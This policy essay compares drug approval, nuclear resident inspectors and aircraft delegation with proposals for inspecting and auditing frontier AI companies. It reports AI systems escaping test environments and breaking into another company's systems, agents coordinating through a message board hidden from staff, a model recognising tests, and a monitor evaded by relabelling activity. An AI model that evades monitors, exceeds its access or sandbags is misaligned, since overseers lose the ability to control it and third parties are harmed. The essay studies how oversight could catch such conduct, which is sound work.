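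AI Now sees a risk in funding the FDA through company fees, because the agency regularly has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. But many drug companies pay these fees, and one application fee is tiny compared with the more than $2 billion a year that the FDA's drug program costs. The regulator ControlAI proposes would depend far more on each company that paid.

The FDA approves most of the applications it receives, but often not on the first attempt. FDA researchers led by Leonard Sacks examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved 151 of them the first time and 222 eventually, or 74 percent. Only about one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches the market, so much of the screening happens before FDA review, when companies abandon most of their candidates.

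In April 2025 the Trump administration began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but they removed people who supported that work, and the agency later asked some of them to return. Five people led the drug center during 2025. The center still approved 46 new drugs that year, though that count doesn't show whether the reviews were as careful as before. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one major trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. The law that lets the agency collect drug fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

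### Why the power to refuse produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's system "approval regulation", which combines required testing with a veto. Without the veto, a company would stop testing once it thought a product was worth selling. The regulator usually wants more proof, so the company keeps testing. The veto also lets the FDA decide how companies test, because a badly designed trial won't win approval.

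The FDA's history supports this argument. Between 1938 and 1962, companies had to show that their drugs were safe but not that they worked. The FDA later reviewed the drugs from that period, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective after companies had been selling them for years.

AI Now makes a similar argument about AI. Fines are a minor expense for the largest technology companies, but a company that can't sell its product has a strong reason to produce whatever evidence the regulator wants. Drug companies also want to keep the FDA's trust because they will need the agency to approve their next drug. This incentive could be stronger for an AI company that releases a new model every few months.

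AI Now would also require evidence of benefits. FDA reviewers weigh a drug's risks against its benefits to patients, while AI companies mostly test for risks and assume their products are useful. A reviewer could weigh these for the acne app in Utah's prescribing pilots, because a doctor can see whether a patient's skin improves. But developers of general-purpose models make few specific claims that a reviewer could check.

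The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now disagree about what should need approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require approval for the underlying model, because one flaw in it can spread to thousands of products, and a second approval for high-risk uses. AI Now thinks FDA methods work best on the finished application, since nobody can list every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. For most harms, AI Now has the better argument. A reviewer can learn far more about bias in a hiring tool by testing the tool than by testing the model inside it. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't submit that use for approval, so officials would have to test the model itself for the most severe dangers.

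### How well an AI model fits the drug process

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients and learn more about the drug each year. An AI model keeps changing, so officials would have to decide when it needs new approval, as with Larch's update. Carpenter and Ezell add that an incident with one version may not be good evidence about another. Officials could limit reviews to large changes. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the June 2026 executive order was meant for step-changes in hacking ability, not incremental versions, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Someone would still have to test each new version to find out how much its abilities had changed.

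Drug reviewers also have agreed measures of harm. Many drugs strain the liver, and reviewers know which blood tests reveal the damage and roughly how it tends to progress. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to require specific tests for frontier models because no agreed set existed. Developers and governments now run many more tests, but a score on a hacking test still doesn't give the probability of a serious attack the way blood tests can indicate the risk of liver failure. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't consider a large enough fall in house prices.

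A drug company can give a new drug to 50 volunteers and stop if they become ill. An AI company can likewise start with a few customers, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. This kind of trial can reveal ordinary mistakes but reveals little about misuse, because the selected customers are unlikely to include criminals. Drug trial volunteers also agree to the risk they take, whereas a user could attack a hospital with a model's help and harm patients who never agreed to take part.

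If AI licensing applied only when a company marketed a model, it would miss internal deployment. This gap matters less for drugs, because an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf does little harm. AI Now describes marketing as the trigger for drug regulation, but the FDA's control begins well before that, when a company first wants to give a drug to a person. The closest equivalent for AI might be requiring permission before employees start using a new model. An official would then review Larch before the company's engineers gave it real work. Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether large training runs should need approval. That would be earlier than any step in the drug process, since a chemist needs no FDA approval to make a new molecule.

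The FDA gets a lot of help from doctors, who decide whether to prescribe a drug, and from insurers, who can refuse to pay for it, so an unapproved drug is hard to sell widely. AI has few such checks, though the companies that rent out computing power could report large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for FDA-style approval of frontier AI may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century. But the FDA learned partly from disasters, and the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to try again. A government could start with the few dangers it can test for now and add others as the tests improve. *Governing AI R&D* warns that normal agency procedures may be too slow for AI, so the law would have to let the regulator update its tests quickly.

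### Approving the harmful and blocking the useful

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by blocking or delaying a useful one. Suppose *p* is the chance that a product is harmful, *B* is the benefit of releasing a good one and *H* is the loss from releasing a bad one. Approval is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the reviewer should approve anything with less than a 10 percent chance of being harmful.

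The reviewer faces more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When an approved drug kills people, their families know what happened, and Congress may ask who signed the approval. When a good drug arrives two years late, the patients who died waiting usually can't be identified, and their families may never have heard of the drug. If a reviewer therefore gives the loss ten times its proper weight, the limit in the example falls from 10 percent to 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. The reviewer would then refuse all products with a risk between 1.1 and 10 percent, even though society would be better off with them.

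The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. In the 1980s, AIDS patients protested against slow approvals, and the agency created faster routes. Deadlines can encourage approval too. Carpenter and two co-authors found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

The pressure to refuse could be stronger for AI than for drugs because the worst outcomes are so severe. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, predicted in June 2026 that without a safety standard, officials would refuse every request to release a model to the public. That prediction was too strong, since the government cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 within weeks without publishing a standard. But an official without a standard can't cite a rule to defend approving or refusing a release, and may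 give in to whoever is pushing hardest.

Delaying approval also has a different effect for AI than for drugs. Another year of drug trials usually gives the reviewer better evidence while the drug stays in a few clinics. If officials hold back a model for a year, its developer may keep using it internally, and other companies may release similar models. Caution is still reasonable when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible. But a reviewer should be able to say what they expect to learn from a delay, such as the result of a particular test, and when.

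### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI partly address the problem of constant updates. Since December 2022 the law has let a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without applying again.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to list the specific changes they expect to make. They then set out how they will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, and what score a new version must reach. Finally, they assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

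The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the example of software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. In its hypothetical trial, the developer tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 facilities and aims for 98 percent accuracy. A change plan might let the developer retrain the software every six months on images from more hospitals. The developer could release a new version under the plan only if it found the vein in at least 98 percent of a fixed set of test images and did no worse than the approved version on any skin tone. To use the software on newborns for the first time, the developer would need a new approval.

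A similar plan could cover many of Larch's updates. The regulator could let the developer make the model faster, correct factual errors or strengthen its filters, as long as the model's scores on tests for hacking and biological weapons stayed below agreed limits. The plan would not cover the update that lets Larch browse the web, because that gives the model a new way to act. It would also be a poor fit for a large new round of training, since the developer might not know in advance which abilities the model would gain.

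Small changes can also add up. Most AI medical devices don't go through the FDA's full approval process. Many reach the market because they are similar to an existing device, which may itself have been allowed because it resembled an older one. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews that found "predicate creep", in which devices gradually move away from the use the FDA originally approved. Suppose Larch scores 20 percent on a hacking test, and its plan allows each update to score up to two points higher than the previous version. After ten updates, Larch could score 40 percent without violating its plan. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every update with the version it originally approved.

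## Inspectors in nuclear plants and delegated inspection in aircraft factories

FDA reviewers judge a drug mainly from data that the company sends them. A nuclear plant or an aircraft factory is harder to judge from a distance, because a valve can stick or a mechanic can skip a step on any day, and the company's staff will know first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore stations its own inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make many official findings on its behalf. AI developers also know more about their systems than any government does, and several writers have proposed putting inspectors inside AI companies.

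### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the agency first tried stationing inspectors at plants in 1974 and launched the full program in 1978. The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each power plant and others at fuel facilities and construction sites.

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed problems it recorded earlier. Employees can bring safety concerns to the inspectors. According to the NRC, they sometimes inspect at night or on weekends, and they give the agency its first assessment after an accident.

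Federal regulations require the plant to give resident inspectors free office space. The plant must also give them the same immediate access as regular employees, once the inspectors have met the same security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. If a backup pump fails to start and then works on the second try, the plant's monthly summary might record only a successful test. A resident inspector can read the original log entry, ask the technician what happened and look at the pump.

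A resident who finds a problem tells the plant's managers and the NRC. The inspector can start enforcement action with the approval of regional managers, according to an NRC job notice. The agency grades each finding by its importance to safety. Findings that matter more to safety lead to more inspections, and in serious cases the NRC can order the reactor to shut down, which a resident normally can't do alone.

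New inspectors have two years to qualify at a regional office, and the NRC then expects them to seek a resident post. A board of at least three people tests how they would handle likely situations. The NRC (2025) has also issued a qualification program that requires few formal courses and ends with a practical assessment. Residents take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years and can stay at one plant for at most seven years.

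### Licenses for reactor operators

The NRC also licenses the people who run the reactor, which is the closest precedent for licensing the people who would run an AGI. A reactor operator handles the controls, and a senior operator directs the work. Only these operators and supervised trainees may operate the controls.

Candidates first take a test on the basics, such as reactor physics and how pumps and valves work. They then take a written exam about their own plant, with 75 questions for operators and another 25 for senior operators. The pass mark is 80 percent. In the operating test, candidates carry out tasks around the plant and respond to emergencies in a simulator that copies its control room. The plant's staff usually write the exam, but NRC examiners approve it and run the operating test.

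An operator's license lasts six years and covers only the named plant. Operators take an operating test every year, and written and medical exams every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or spend 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again. An operator who fails requalification must retrain and pass before returning to work. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for reasons including lying to the agency, deliberately breaking rules, and drug or alcohol use. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it later fined individual operators.

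An equivalent AI license would probably cover only a few important posts, since thousands of employees may use a model like Larch every day. A developer might need a licensed person to start a large training run, give the model access to a new system or decide whether to shut it down. In the simulator, a candidate could watch a replayed incident in which an AI agent copies a password, and decide which systems to cut off first. The license would cover only Larch, and the operator would have to requalify after a major update.

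Someone with a license would also have to be available at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so each post would need at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training.

The exam would be the hardest part to copy. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to build a realistic simulator, and operators follow written procedures for most emergencies. Nobody can yet write a complete set of procedures for an AI system that might deceive its operators. An AI operator's license could show that someone can handle known kinds of incident and knows when to stop the system. That would be useful, but weaker evidence of competence than a reactor license.

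### How aircraft manufacturers certify their own work

The 1958 law that created the FAA let it delegate some of its work. To reduce delays, the agency began letting engineers at approved companies certify certain modifications to aircraft in the 1960s, according to the FAA's rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). That rule created the present system, under which a unit inside a company can act for the FAA.

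When Boeing designs a new brake, for example, it agrees with the FAA on a plan that lists the safety rules the brake must meet and the tests that will show it meets them. The FAA decides which findings to make itself. For the rest, a Boeing engineer in the delegated unit checks the results and, if the brake passes, signs a finding with the same legal force as the FAA's own. Once the FAA has approved the design of the whole aircraft, each plane off the production line still needs an airworthiness certificate, which the unit can also issue.

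Delegation saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know its designs better than any official could. But they work for the company that wants the approval. The FAA used to choose which Boeing engineers acted for it, and they reported to FAA staff. After Boeing joined the new system in 2009, it chose them and they reported to its own managers.

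### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor gave a false reading, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

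The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing's unit also handled the safety assessment of the flight controls that MCAS used.

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software work at low speeds. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. In 2016 the training officials agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

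In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and the company judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that at least four members of Boeing's delegated unit knew of the result, but no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. Regulators grounded the model for 20 months.

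The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA's specialists didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated staff who responded reported potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

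But delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA's own officials made the decision about the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis. With more engineers, the FAA might have found the flaw earlier, but its managers would still have had to act on it.

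### The reform law and the door-plug failure

Congress rewrote the certification rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each member of a delegated unit and assigns advisers whom members can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical design features.

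In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug in the factory and put it back without its four retaining bolts, and no one had recorded the removal. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency's oversight had been too lenient, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025). The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories.

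The FAA, not Boeing, had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft since 2019, but its final check didn't catch the missing bolts because the cabin wall covered the plug by then. An inspector might have caught the mistake while the plug was open, or by asking why the factory had no record of the work.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. The previous renewal was also for three years, though Boeing had asked for five, Air Freight News reported. That September the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for hundreds of violations. Even after the 2020 law, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressured a member of the delegated unit to sign off on a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

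Later that month the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again. The FAA (2025) announced that its inspectors and Boeing's staff would issue them in alternate weeks, and it compared the results. If FAA inspectors had found six defects per 100 aircraft and Boeing's staff had found two, that would have suggested that Boeing's staff were missing some. After eight months the findings were comparable, and the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 from July 20.

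This was a sensible test of routine inspections, because the FAA and Boeing were doing the same job on similar aircraft. It provided little evidence about whether Boeing's engineers would report a design flaw like the one in MCAS, which might come up once in a decade.

Meanwhile, in November 2025 the FAA extended its delegation program to some certification of pilots and other aviation workers, according to the NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation.

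### Staff, pay and cost

The NRC has roughly 2,800 employees and costs a little under $1 billion a year, nearly all of which it recovers from the companies it regulates. The annual fee for a power reactor is more than $5 million. Resident inspectors are typically at grade 13 of the federal scale, which paid about $106,000 to $138,000 in most of the country in 2025. They may also get a one-time payment of 15 to 30 percent of their salary when they move to a new site, according to an NRC job notice.

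The NRC is losing experienced people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by Congress's audit office, found that the agency had lost a net total of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirements. A 2024 law lets the NRC hire people faster and pay them more. By July 2026 the NRC had used it only to give 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses.

The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. NRC officials have also proposed cutting total inspection hours by 40 percent, according to Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026). The officials said the cut would not affect resident inspectors. But residents are generalists who rely on visiting specialists in subjects such as security and radiation protection, so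 fewer visits could still leave problems undiscovered.

The FAA employs more than 40,000 people, but most work in air traffic control. During the 737 MAX's certification, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of around 1,500. FAA safety inspectors earn roughly what NRC resident inspectors do. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed nearly 400 probationary FAA employees, though it said none were air traffic controllers or critical safety staff.

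An inspection program for AI companies could be much smaller than either agency. With two residents at each of five to ten frontier developers, the government would need 10 to 20 people. Bank supervision may be a better guide to the workload. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that argues for treating AI developers similarly. Teams of that size at five to ten developers would total 75 to 200 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year including overhead, the largest version would cost $60 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend. Recruiting would be harder than funding the program, because the best candidates could earn several times a federal salary at the companies they inspected.

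### Proposals for inspectors inside AI companies

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The idea got much more attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The evaluators' access resembles that of NRC resident inspectors, but because they come from private organizations, they lack the inspectors' authority.

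*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar safety work. The evaluators would read internal records, interview staff and test the company's safeguards. They would be at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter.

The best evidence for this comes from a trial at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's software for monitoring AI agents inside the company covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. METR's evaluator found that changing one setting altered the label, so the monitor would miss the activity. An outside tester with access only to the model could not have found this flaw, because it was in the company's systems.

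An insider can also watch a model change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 that tracked how often the model mentioned that it might be taking a test. The rate rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Later training can hide the signs of this recognition, so someone who sees only the finished model may miss them. The FAA's final check of the Alaska Airlines jet had a similar weakness.

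The timing of tests also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing before a public release couldn't have prevented this, because the break-in happened long before that stage.

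A resident inspector at Larch's developer might start the day by reviewing the alerts that AI agents triggered overnight. The company's dashboard shows 40 alerts, all closed. The inspector opens ten and finds that an employee closed three of them within seconds, including one in which Larch had tried to obtain a password. The inspector asks the employee why they closed the three so quickly, then checks whether the password still works. In its quarterly report, the company might have said only that staff had reviewed every alert.

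AI inspectors would still depend on the company more than nuclear inspectors do. A nuclear inspector can look at a valve, but most of the evidence about an AI agent is in logs that the company collects, and there are too many for a small team to read. Inspectors could use other AI models to search the logs, but METR found such models often unreliable when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees might move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them.

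Writers disagree on whether inspectors need to be based on site. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that they mostly don't, since AI work, like banking, happens on computers, and British bank regulators tend not to station staff at banks. Charnock and colleagues prefer to have inspectors on site, partly for security, because a company can then keep its most sensitive systems off the internet and give evaluators company laptops. Being on site seems right for examining a model's weights or testing live safeguards, but routine reports could go to an office elsewhere.

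A more ambitious plan would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies to verify a joint slowdown. Under the proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), inspectors could read code, internal messages and records of computing use, but not change anything. Governments would look for secret projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies had declared. The article compares the plan with Americans and Russians counting each other's nuclear warheads. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, while an inspector who reads an AI company's code could take home its methods. The article argues that spies can already steal most of those methods. Even if that is true, a government could still refuse to make stealing them easier.

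In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that private evaluators should inspect AI companies for the US government and be able to contact it directly. He thinks that the government lacks the expertise, that private groups already have good relations with the companies' safety teams, and that stationing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Under his plan, the evaluators could report a danger, but an official would have to decide how to respond. NRC resident inspectors have a similar limit, but the NRC has a legal procedure for stopping a reactor. Leicht would rely at first on phone calls from the White House, though he accepts that a law would be better.

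AI companies still decide what evaluators can see. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials start serving the companies they oversee instead of the public. Some do so because they hope for a well-paid job in the industry. Others have no corrupt intent but come to share the views of the company staff they see every day, and inspectors who work inside a company are especially exposed to this.

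To keep resident inspectors independent, the NRC limits them to seven years at a plant, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and makes them disclose any existing relationships. These rules don't protect the independence of the managers above them. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The hole had grown while resident inspectors were at the plant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

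Seven years would be a long time at an AI company. An inspector who started in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, could stay until 2027. The legal scholar Peter Wills proposes rotating AI supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He would also have teams examine the same issue at several companies. If a team ran the same simulated attack against every developer's monitoring system, an inspector who had grown too friendly with one company would find it harder to excuse a poor result there.

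Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder to hire inspectors. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for an AI company or might want to. Charnock and colleagues would therefore require inspectors to disclose past connections rather than ban everyone who has them. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait one year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar wait might be a reasonable start for AI inspectors, especially if the government paid them during it.

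Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them, because they will no longer depend on an invitation. A legal right of entry would help, but Davis-Besse shows that it isn't enough, since the NRC gave way there despite having that right and the power to order a shutdown.

Inspectors also need employees to talk to them. Federal law bars nuclear companies from punishing workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and disputed their account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak. A law on AI inspectors could specify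 what employees may tell them.

### When a company's staff could act for the regulator

If Larch's developer changed the model twice a week, a small agency could not test every version. The agency might let a unit inside the company certify that routine updates stay within an approved change plan, similar to those the FDA uses for medical devices. But company staff should not decide whether a new kind of ability is safe. The FAA left the assessment of MCAS to Boeing's unit without having properly examined Boeing's assumptions about the system.

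The unit's members would need protection from the managers who want to release the model. The regulator could approve their appointments, set rules for their pay and require the company to get its consent before dismissing any of them. They should also be able to call an official without asking a manager. The fines the FAA proposed in 2025 suggest that banning pressure from managers isn't enough by itself, though they also show that the FAA can find out when it happens.

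The developer would have to report any change that undermined an earlier finding, even if the change seemed minor to its engineers. If the agency had approved Larch on the assumption that it could work unsupervised for only an hour, it would need to know when Larch could do so for ten. The report would also have to reach the official who relied on the assumption. In the case of MCAS, some FAA staff knew about the change, but the key engineers did not.

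The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to repeat some of the work. If the company's unit certified 100 updates in a year and wrongly passed five, a regulator that retested ten at random would have about a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and one that retested 30 would have about an 84 percent chance. The regulator would also need enough people to take over certification, as the FAA did in 2019 when it began issuing all 737 MAX certificates itself. Without them, it could withdraw the delegation only by stopping the company's updates, including those that fix security flaws.

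## What an audit of a frontier AI company would check

If a developer's own staff certify its updates, outsiders still have to check how well they do it. Brundage and colleagues offer the fullest plan for such checks, in which private auditors would examine the whole company, not just its latest model.

Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that wants to make audits of this kind effective and universal (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). AVERI isn't seeking corporate clients. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms or new companies could do the audits. Some of his co-authors on the plan work for organizations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it.

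### The risks an audit would cover

The plan sorts the risks into four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack or a fraud.
- Unintended behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting a customer's files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of users' data.
- "Emergent social phenomena", which are harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

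Brundage and colleagues compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. The four categories covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's cars, and those that did little harm, such as made-up citations in a book. This is good evidence that the list fits the harms people have already noticed, though it can't show that the list will fit new ones.

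The plan leaves out broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their thinking, since an auditor can't easily trace those to one company's decisions. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act includes the social category at all, so an audit limited to the duties in those state laws wouldn't check whether a chatbot was making lonely users lonelier.

### Models, hardware and governance

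Auditors would look at three parts of the company. The first is its models and the systems around them, including unfinished models, versions made for particular customers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the security systems that control who can log in.

Auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware, including how many chips it has and what each group of chips is being used for. A large block of unexplained computing could mean that the company is training a model it hasn't announced, or that managers don't know what their researchers are running. Auditors would report that lack of oversight as a problem too.

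Finally, an audit would check governance, which covers who approves a release, who can stop one, how the company responds to incidents and whether employees feel free to cut corners. Auditors need this information partly to judge their other evidence. For example, a reassuring test report deserves less trust if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

### How an audit can be right about a part and wrong about the company

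An auditor can describe one model accurately and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor who checks only the public model may miss a riskier internal one. Suppose auditors spend two months on the public version of Larch and find it well controlled, while the company's engineers are using a more capable successor that has fewer filters and can reach internal servers. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal tests, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff later explained that the agents had worked together for months and left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about.

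The company may also change the settings after the audit. Say Larch's filter blocks any request it rates at least 50 percent likely to be dangerous, and the auditors test it at that setting. A month later, customers complain about refusals and the company raises the limit to 80 percent. The model is the same, but it now answers a request that the filter rates at 70 percent.

Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One copy of Larch can read confidential files but can't reach the internet, and another can browse the web but can't open the files. Each passes its own test. Then an engineer gives them a shared folder for notes, so the first copy can save a customer list there and the second can post it online. Conversely, strict controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

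Finally, a company with a secure product can still have weak internal security. Larch's public service may verify its users and block hacking requests, but a thief who copies the weights from a researcher's account can run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

A complete list of the company's models, systems and settings would prevent many of these mistakes, but the company writes the list. The assurance levels differ mainly in how thoroughly auditors check that the list is complete and accurate.

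### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Who performs it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | One organization or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
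| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, training and computing records, safety cases, staff interviews | Accredited auditors, with specialists where needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, and internal messages about safety | Several accredited auditors under a lead auditor | Several million dollars a year |
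| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and visits at short notice | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get around the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss an ability that takes great skill to bring out and, because they take most of the company's statements on trust, anything it hides.

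AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and read records of past release decisions. Suppose the company ran a hacking test ten times, got scores between 20 and 45 percent, and reported only the 20 percent score. An AAL-1 auditor who ran a similar test once and got 25 percent would see nothing wrong, while an AAL-2 auditor could find the other nine results in the testing logs. AAL-2 auditors can also find careless work and rules that employees ignore. But they assume that their samples are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them, so they could miss a secret model.

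At AAL-3, auditors follow the company for years, are allowed to investigate anything, and review major decisions as managers make them. They would catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as the company tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues took this idea from arms control and think that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it. The auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. They could detect even fairly small secret training runs, but not a method of evasion that the designers had not imagined. The estimate of several million dollars a year looks low, since a single team of 20 would cost $6 million at $300,000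 a person.

The plan recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 have some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They don't have what AAL-3 requires. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors' assignments were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

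### Why the top levels are so difficult

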